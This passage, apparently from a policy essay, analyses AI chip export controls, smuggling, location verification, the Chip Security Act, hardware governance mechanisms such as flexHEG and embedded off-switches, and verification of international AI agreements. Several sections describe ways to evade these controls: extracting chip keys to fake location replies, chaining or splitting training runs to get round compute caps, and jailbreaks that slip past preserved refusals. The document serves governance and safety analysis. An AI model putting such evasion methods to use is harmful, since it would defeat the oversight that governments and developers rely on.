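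The controls still have some value. Smugglers charge a premium, they can't offer Nvidia's support, and their 660,000 H100-equivalents were only about 3% of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The controls probably explain part of that difference, though American companies would have outspent Chinese ones without them.

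### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling on this scale is possible partly because nobody routinely checks where a chip goes after the sale. Location verification would let the chip itself supply the evidence. One way to do it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, into each chip and records a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can recognise a message signed with the private one, but cannot forge such a message.
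2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
5. The server turns the delay into a maximum distance.

The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after a time $t$, the signal had time to go there and back, so the distance $d$ is at most

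$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. In 5 milliseconds light covers 1,500 km, so a chip that replies within that time is no more than 750 km away. In practice it is probably a good deal closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and the chip needs a moment to sign. But a cautious server would still assume 750 km, in case a cheat had found a faster connection.

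For a server in Singapore, this is enough to rule out China, whose mainland is much more than 750 km away. A server in Taipei would need a much faster reply to rule it out, because a long stretch of the Chinese coast is within 750 km. Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles.

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, or it could be in the next building on a congested network. Because the chip's owner can add delay but can't remove it, the method can confirm that a chip is near a permitted location but can't show that it is in China. Regulators have to treat slow or missing replies as a reason to ask questions or send an inspector. A smuggler can also keep the chips offline, in which case regulators learn that the chips are missing but not where they went.

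The test works only if the private key stays secret. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip to Shenzhen and leaves a computer in Singapore to answer for it. If the computer has to forward each random number to the chip, the round trip of more than 5,000 km adds at least 17 milliseconds, and the chip fails the test. If the smuggler has extracted the key, the computer can sign the reply and send it within the 5-millisecond limit. The owner of a smuggled chip can work on extracting the key in private for as long as it takes, much as people who bought DVD players could look for the keys inside them. Chips can be better protected than DVDs were because each one can have its own key, so an attacker who spent a week in a laboratory on one chip would have to repeat the work for the next. But a design flaw that let software read the keys would expose every chip of that model.

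### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to locate exported AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), a company could comply through inspections of its premises, sworn statements, or a signal from the chip when it connects. The signal is the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found it the cheapest. Sworn statements would provide little or no physical control, because the government would have to trust the company's word.

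The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, saying its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Asianet Newsable reported the same month that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the bill. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could certainly meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

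Support for tougher chip export controls grew in November 2026, after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act and two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The first of these would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the second would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. In early December the leaders of both chambers agreed to keep all three measures in the final bill, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

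Nvidia had already announced, on 30 November 2026, that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in GPU computing) outside the United States would have to use a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites.

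Fleet Intelligence is a program that runs on the customer's servers, not a lock built into the chip. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控* explains that the program collects basic information about the GPUs and their servers and sends it to a platform that Nvidia runs. Operators can use the results to show American officials that they have complied. The program has no satellite locator or remote switch. It can check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine, which makes reports harder to fake. But the customer controls the server, so a smuggler can avoid reporting by never installing the program.

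The tool should therefore work best on operators who want to prove that they are honest. A vice-president of one server company with customers in Malaysia, for example, told Martin that the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its orders approved. Companies that need next year's chips have a strong reason to keep Nvidia satisfied, but a front company that plans to disappear after one large shipment does not. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to customers who refuse. Epoch AI's figures also imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 100,000 GPUs would make up less than 1% of it even if each counted as two H100s.

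Nvidia set this requirement itself and can drop it, as DJI dropped its no-fly zones. The Chip Security Act would make that harder, but it would only reveal where chips are, without giving anyone a way to switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to check for a valid licence before operating.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

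A chip can pass every location check and still be used by someone who isn't allowed to buy it. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Fortune (2025). They planned to build AI models on Nvidia servers in data centres there and take the models home. No chip crossed a border illegally. The export controls restricted the hardware, but the engineers needed only the models built on it, which could be carried in a suitcase.

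Renting of this kind became a large business. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted.

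On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released a rule against remote access to advanced computing by restricted companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country on an American list. The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad, and data centres already serving such companies had 90 days to get a licence. Operators must find out who owns their customers, and a data centre that can't or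 won't answer counts as a warning sign.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that report their shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The bureau maintains that a 2023 rule had already banned these rentals, though some companies had built data centres believing the rentals were legal.

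The limit of twelve million units is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would perform about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations in three months. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, roughly forty times as many. A customer just below the limit would therefore struggle to train a leading model. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of such a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so the same customer could run about twenty copies at once.

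Companies might try to get round the limit by splitting their work among several data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share a workload, which should cover a training run spread over several sites. The bureau would find it harder to connect small, separate rentals made through front companies, because it would have to trace ownership through company registers in many countries. In those cases, the control depends on operators filling in paperwork honestly.

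### Do the controls create a rival industry?

A common objection to chip controls is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls useless. Chinese companies have little reason to buy Huawei's worse chips while they can buy Nvidia's, but cutting off Nvidia guarantees Huawei a market. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes such predictions seriously. If they come true, the United States will have given up a chokepoint to delay China by a few years.

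So far the delay looks substantial. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The main constraint is the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that the December 2024 controls restricted an important input. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

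These figures show that the rival industry is small, but not that it would have been smaller without the controls. Sastry and colleagues report the counterargument that China was seeking independence in chips long before October 2022. China's response in 2025 supports this, since it restricted imports of the H20 when the United States allowed sales again. A government that turns down a foreign chip it could buy probably wants its own industry for reasons beyond the ban, including the fear of a future one. The controls have very likely increased that fear and the spending it drives, but access to American chips would not have removed the fear.

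The objection may be stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's processors becomes the main limit. This chokepoint, like the one in uranium enrichment, lasts only until other countries master the technology, so the controls are most useful if governments use the time before then.

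### States, companies and small groups

Chip controls limit a large state's total compute much more than they limit any one project. China has fewer chips than it would like, so its companies can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. But the chips that smugglers brought in by the end of 2025 roughly matched the holdings of a leading American developer. If the Chinese government collected enough of them in one place, it could probably train a very capable model despite the export rules. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had already used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. The controls are presumably a much higher barrier for a state with fewer engineers, smugglers and chip factories.

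Companies are easier to influence. A cloud provider with offices, shareholders and a need for more chips can't easily ignore a licensing rule. But the rules also burden companies that have done nothing wrong. The vice-president who welcomed Fleet Intelligence also complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Encryption controls lost support partly because they burdened honest users too, but chip controls affect far fewer users, most of them businesses that can afford lawyers.

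Chip controls hardly affect small groups. These groups could never have afforded to train a leading model, and they can run an open-weight one on rented or consumer hardware, in quantities far below any threshold in the rules. Sastry and colleagues accept that governing compute works less well for such groups. Every improvement in efficiency makes this problem worse by letting the same hardware do more.

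Export controls also don't cover the companies that already have the chips. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where the models most likely to escape their developers' control are presumably being trained. Keeping GPUs from Chinese buyers doesn't stop an American developer from training a misaligned system, and may encourage the developer to hurry if it thinks its lead is temporary. Chip controls would reduce that danger only if they also limited how owners could use their chips.

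## Could chips or inspectors enforce a limit on how AI is used?

Export controls affect who can own advanced chips. Limiting what owners do with them requires checking the computation, using hardware in the chips, inspectors, or both. Nobody has yet built a system that could do this reliably against a government determined to cheat, though several researchers have described in detail how one might work.

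### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ambitious one called flexHEG. It would add a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to every advanced AI chip, and could apply whatever rules its controllers choose.

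The guarantee processor is a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It monitors the data and instructions going in and out, checks them against the rules, and signs a statement of the result. This is a form of attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs. The statement might confirm that a model took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design. Rival governments could then prove that they were keeping an agreement without showing each other their best models.

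The secure enclosure is a sealed case around both processors. If somebody opens it, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the device has to disable the chip if the rule restricts future use, because otherwise the owner could openly break the seal and keep using it. If the rule only requires checking how the chip has been used, it is enough that the case shows signs of tampering.

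The case is difficult to build partly because of ordinary problems with heat and repairs. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, as much as a small electric heater, and the case has to release that heat without letting anyone in. Technicians also can't replace a broken chip without opening the case. A case around a whole rack of servers would be quicker to design, but it would need repairs more often, and an attacker who got into it would reach many chips at once.

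The rules can change after the chips are sold. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough parties on a fixed list had signed them (say, five of seven governments), so no single government could impose or lift a restriction. To stop owners from ignoring an update, each chip would need a new licence every few months, and the licence would specify the oldest version of the rules still allowed. With three-month licences, an owner could delay a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make owners more dependent on whoever issues them. Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing buyers a minimum level of service that no update could remove, but if that permanent part had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

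### Counting operations across many chips

A cap on the total compute used to train a model is one of the simpler rules that chips could check. Without those checks, inspectors would depend on the developer's own figures. A developer could claim that 80% of a data centre was answering customers' questions when all of it was training a model, or report one long training run as several unrelated ones.

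Counting operations is hard because thousands of chips pass their results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this total to its own 2,000, it counts its own operations twice and gets 5,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to its data. Chips send their whole log along with their data. When processor $i$ receives data from processor $j$, it updates its entry for each chip $s$ as follows:

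$$L_i(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(s),\, L_j(s)\big)$$

Here $L_i(s)$ is the highest count for chip $s$ that processor $i$ has seen. The compute behind a result is the sum of all the entries, $\sum_s L_i(s)$. In the example, A's log would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange anyway. The chips would also encrypt their traffic so that nobody could alter the counts in transit. By a rough estimate, encrypting the fast links between H100s would take about 3% of their computing power.

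A developer might try to evade the cap by stopping a run just below it, copying out the half-trained model, and bringing it back in as "data" for a new run with a fresh count. The proposal therefore requires an auditor either to approve large amounts of incoming data or to confirm that the data have existed for some time. If the waiting period is three months and each run may use $10^{26}$ operations, a developer who wanted $10^{27}$ would have to chain about ten runs. Petrie and Aarne estimate this would take at least 30 months, which is a long delay in this field. But honest developers also want fresh data, and would probably find the audits and waiting periods a considerable nuisance.

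### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

With only one guarantee processor per chip, an attacker has only one thing to defeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. The licensing works like this:

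1. When the chip is turned on, every block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner sends to a licensing authority.
3. The authority uses its private key to sign a licence for that particular number.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is wired into its circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working.

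The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence, because that licence is for a different number. There are $2^{128}$ possible numbers (about $3 \times 10^{38}$), so a block is extremely unlikely to repeat one even after trillions of licences. The chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its licence, so the authority doesn't need to send a signal to turn it off. The switch would therefore work on a stolen chip in an unknown building with no internet connection.

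The main design also avoids the weakness that defeated DVD copy protection, where every player contained a secret key. These blocks contain only the public key, which can't be used to make licences. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, and repeat this on each chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 transistors too few once designers add protection against tampering. That may be right, but even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the chip.

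The more serious weakness is the authority's private key. Anyone who stole it could license every chip, and if someone destroyed all the copies, no chip would run. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence, keeping backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would make theft harder, but they might not reassure buyers. Foreign customers had no reason to want the Clipper chip, and they may not want a processor that other governments can switch off.

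The blocks also don't detect what the chip is computing, so the authority would need other evidence to decide whether an owner deserved a new licence.

### How close are these mechanisms to working?

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how ready they are. They include inspections and export controls as well as functions inside chips. The table below gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
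|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Location verification, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only when several governments have signed |

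The mechanisms an international treaty would need most are among the least mature. The ratings come from published papers rather than tests, and some mechanisms appear at more than one level because they have easier and harder versions. The pattern still makes sense, because a national regulator can take a company to court for false reporting, but a treaty has to work even if a government is helping its companies cheat.

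Even a finished design would take years to put into use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all the leading chips, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Old chips no longer good enough to train a leading model could still run one. Attaching new parts to existing servers might take only two to four years, but the parts would be easier to bypass, and the companies that run the servers would have to cooperate.

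The delay is a problem because governments can impose a standard design only while a few companies make the best chips. Ansari thinks developing and installing the hardware may take about as long as those companies' dominance lasts.

Lennart Heim, who has worked on several of these proposals, is also cautious. Ansari cites work in which Heim and colleagues judged that cloud companies couldn't yet verify the details of customers' computations without looking at their code or data. They also warned that customers could split a training run among several companies. Heim and two other co-authors warned that intrusive controls on compute could infringe civil liberties and entrench inequalities of power. Sastry and colleagues, including Heim, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

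As with location verification, the hardest technical problem is probably that owners can tamper with a chip in private for as long as they like. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in the security features of commercial processors. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $10 billion at $1 million a chip, but only $10 million at $1,000 a chip.

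Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. For companies and criminal groups, breaking it only has to cost more than obeying the rules; for states, breaking it only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as a broken seal does in a nuclear plant. This standard is sensible for a country that lets inspectors in, but much less useful for smuggled chips or a country that leaves the agreement, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that manufactures chips could also build in a hidden weakness, so inspectors would need to take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design.

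### What would an inspector find in a data centre?

Finding a large data centre is much easier than finding out what it has been computing, because computation leaves no physical trace that shows whether it was permitted. Enriched uranium stays enriched, so an inspector who arrives a month late can still measure it. Training a forbidden model and running a permitted one both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, using the same chips and electricity. Once the operator has cleared the memory, the hardware looks just as it did before, and the forbidden model may be on a few drives in another building.

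Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic during a run, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to disguise the training. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Inspectors therefore need evidence recorded during the computation. In one method that Petrie and Aarne describe, the hardware takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the snapshot changes. The developer keeps the full snapshots and, during an audit, has to produce ones that match the hashes, along with the code and data that lead from each snapshot to the next. It would be very hard to invent a false history afterwards that matched the stored hashes. But the auditor would see a lot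 of secret material, and the method covers only chips that have the recording hardware.

### Six layers of verification

Because every method has gaps, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for a combination that could work against a determined government. Heim is one of the authors. They want inspectors to establish that the declared computing is what the government claims, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of evidence:

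- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do;
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work (flexHEG is one example);
- sensors such as power meters, which show roughly how much computing took place, while trusted machines repeat samples of the declared work;
- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers;
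- interviews with staff;
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

The chip features could give the most detailed evidence, but a government may not trust chips that its rival supplied. Taps and sensors also need research, but they could work with existing chips. The last three layers need no new technology and could start soon. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A defector exposed Biopreparat, part of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, so human sources may be more than a temporary measure. However, a secret training run would involve far fewer people than that programme did.

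If the six layers failed independently and each had an even chance of catching a violation, only one violation in 64 would escape them all. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which seems somewhat optimistic. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and the taps and sensors might rely on the same trusted computers for analysis. Baker and colleagues also expect that it will remain possible to evade the technical layers until substantial research is done.

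The scheme is also meant only for very large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller ones would require more precise measurements and more intrusion into ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip features and network taps might eventually cover small uses of a leading model. They don't expect the other layers to do so, because a small project involves few people and its power use could fall within a meter's margin of error.

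### Checking a complete halt

Some proposed treaties would stop frontier training altogether or let governments pause it. Ansari describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine a register of chips with licences and limits on the number of operations.

To enforce a halt, governments would have to know where the advanced chips are, stop or supervise the production of new ones, and check what the existing ones are doing. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, have assessed the technical means of doing this. According to Ansari, they consider regular inspections of data centres and monitoring for new chip factories technically ready. Satellite images and electricity records could show whether existing factories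 had shut down. But Barnett and colleagues give mechanisms inside chips a low rating because there are no working prototypes.

A broad halt is therefore easier to check than a detailed limit, because an inspector only has to see that a factory is closed. Checking becomes harder if the treaty lets companies keep running their existing models, since they could use the same chips to train new ones. Governments could avoid this by shutting down the data centres as well, but customers who depend on them would object, and states would be much less likely to agree to the treaty.

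### Why is harmful use harder to check than training?

A device can check a cap on training compute by comparing the amount used with the limit, but a rule against harmful use depends on what someone intends to do with the result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws, where a device cannot detect whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also depends on purpose, but its inspectors can at least look for suspicious chemicals, whereas harmless and harmful computations may be identical.

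Harmful use is also easier to miss, because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG would govern only the most compute-intensive work, and that governments would still need ordinary intelligence gathering to find terrorists with unregulated chips.

The best protection flexHEG chips could offer against misuse is "controlled deployment". A model trained on flexHEG chips could leave them only in encrypted form, and only other approved chips could decrypt and run it. Those chips would check that the model's filters and refusal training were still in place. If this worked, someone who stole the weights could not run the model or train its refusals away, which alignment cannot prevent by itself.

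But the hardware would protect the refusals only from removal. A jailbreak leaves the weights and filters unchanged, so the chip would detect nothing wrong when the model answered a harmful request. Controlled deployment would therefore prevent misuse only as well as the refusals and filters it preserved. It also wouldn't cover models that are already public or models trained on other chips.

A rule that hardware can check may still be the wrong rule. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations doesn't show that the model is safe. Someone still has to work out how many operations correspond to danger.

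### Warnings from arms control

Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley considers a fairly modest deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint office check records of chip use. Neither country would have to stop these runs, and each would accept monitoring because it wanted warning of what the other was doing.

He warns that solving one problem of verification can worsen another. Records that show compliance may also reveal valuable secrets, but if the two countries share less, more doubt remains. They could use AI to learn more from the limited records, but the same analysis would help each country infer what the other wanted to hide. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

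FlexHEG is designed to break this cycle by proving a narrow claim and revealing nothing else. It might help a lot if both governments trusted the hardware, but each would first need to inspect designs, factories and samples, and some of that access could also reveal secrets.

Even good monitoring helps only if both sides want restraint, and Petrie and colleagues have a simple model of when they would. They find that an agreement would be stable if three conditions held:

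- inspectors would catch a cheat early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the race at or below 75%;
- both sides put the risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race at 10% or more;
- neither side thinks that winning would be more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power.

A short calculation shows how these numbers fit together. Give the present balance a value of 1 and winning a value of 1.5, and count both defeat and catastrophe as zero. The expected value of cheating is then

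$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$$

This is almost the same as the value of keeping the agreement. If a government thought winning was worth 3 instead, cheating would be worth about 2, and it would cheat even if inspectors worked just as quickly. Daley's deal has the same weakness, because a country that expects a small lead to become permanent dominance has little reason to warn its rival.

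### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not announced any limits or inspections. Their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and the next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

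On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of the technology. Whether the talks took place is unconfirmed.

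Even if they did, this arrangement is much weaker than the one Daley describes, because neither country has to declare a training run or show anyone its records. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it works only if a government that has had an accident chooses to report it.

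## How long would a limit on computing power hold back misuse?

Even a perfectly enforced cap on training compute would hold back misuse only for a while, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. By published estimates, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take $10^{24}$ in one to four years. A cap also doesn't stop people from getting a capable model in other ways, such as downloading one.

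### How fast does the necessary compute fall?

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor $g$ every year. If it needs $C_0$ operations now, the number of years until it needs only a smaller amount $C_1$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln g}$$

*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives estimates of $g$ from 3 to 60.

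The figure of 3 is the older one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that a model's error in predicting text, $L$, depends on its number of weights $N$ and its amount of training data $D$, and that better methods act like extra weights and extra data:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{aY})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bY})^{\beta}}$$

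Here $Y$ is the number of years since a starting date, $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly methods improve, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so the compute needed for a given error falls at the rate $a + b$. In the best fit, it halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

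*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper from Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale of capability. Its main method gives a factor of 6, with a range from 2 to 50. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to reach a given score on a combined index of ten benchmarks. A weighted average across scores gave about 60, while the median gave 16.

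The table applies the formula to two cases, both starting from $10^{26}$ operations. In the first, the requirement falls to $10^{24}$, which about 320 H100s could perform in three months. In the second, it falls to $3 \times 10^{21}$, which one good gaming GPU could perform in about a year.

| Yearly fall in necessary compute | Years until $10^{24}$ | Years until one gaming GPU is enough |
|---|---|---|
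| 3 times | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The last column is much shakier, because it assumes that a trend continues through more than four further powers of ten.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, and their data stop in 2023. Scher included gains from post-training and measured catch-up, meaning how soon anyone can match an existing model. Followers know that the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's outputs, so they may improve faster than leaders. Catch-up is the better measure for misuse because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

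But the higher figure is fragile. At one score, the method gave an implausible fall of about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* objected that a couple of models that used unusually large amounts of computing power drove the result. When Scher removed them, the average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The remaining objections are that developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks and that newer models often reason for longer before answering. Even so, the commenter's own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

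Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and guesses a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the hundredfold fall takes two years.

### Would progress continue under a cap?

All these rates come from a period when developers were rapidly increasing their compute, by about 5 times a year for the largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A cap would end that growth and might also end some of the progress.

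*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the older design needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer in runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as much in runs of $3 \times 10^{16}$. If the trend continues to $10^{23}$ operations, the transformer and later changes together reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000. If so, much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at a larger scale, and developers who couldn't scale up further would improve more slowly. But the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ operations, so the result depends on extending the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

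*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute has driven most of the progress at the frontier. Frontier models' use of compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. This suggests that a cap on compute could help restrain the leading developers. It would help less against misuse, because the same study finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where better methods reduce the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities.

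A cap on computing power would probably slow progress, but it might also direct research towards efficiency gains that make the cap less effective. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit, researchers might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

A fixed cap also wouldn't stop the leading developers from advancing. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a training run at the cap two years from now will achieve what would take nine times as much compute today. To hold capabilities constant, governments would have to keep lowering the cap and monitor smaller and smaller computers. Anthony Aguirre, who proposes a worldwide limit of $10^{27}$ operations, accepts this in the "How to not build AGI" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He expects the limit to become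 harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, but thinks it would provide valuable time. His main concern is superintelligence rather than misuse.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can cut training compute suddenly rather than gradually. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. That 33-fold reduction equals about three years of progress if the compute needed falls threefold each year.

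DistilBERT is old and tiny by current standards, and companies seldom disclose how much they used distillation to build their newer models. Scher compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from copying larger models.

The saving also excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Someone has to train a capable model before anybody can distil it, so a worldwide cap imposed early enough would limit the students as well as the teachers. A cap imposed after the teacher exists would limit the students much less. The teacher's owner could restrict who uses it, but would then have to distinguish customers collecting training data from those asking ordinary questions.

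### More compute for each answer

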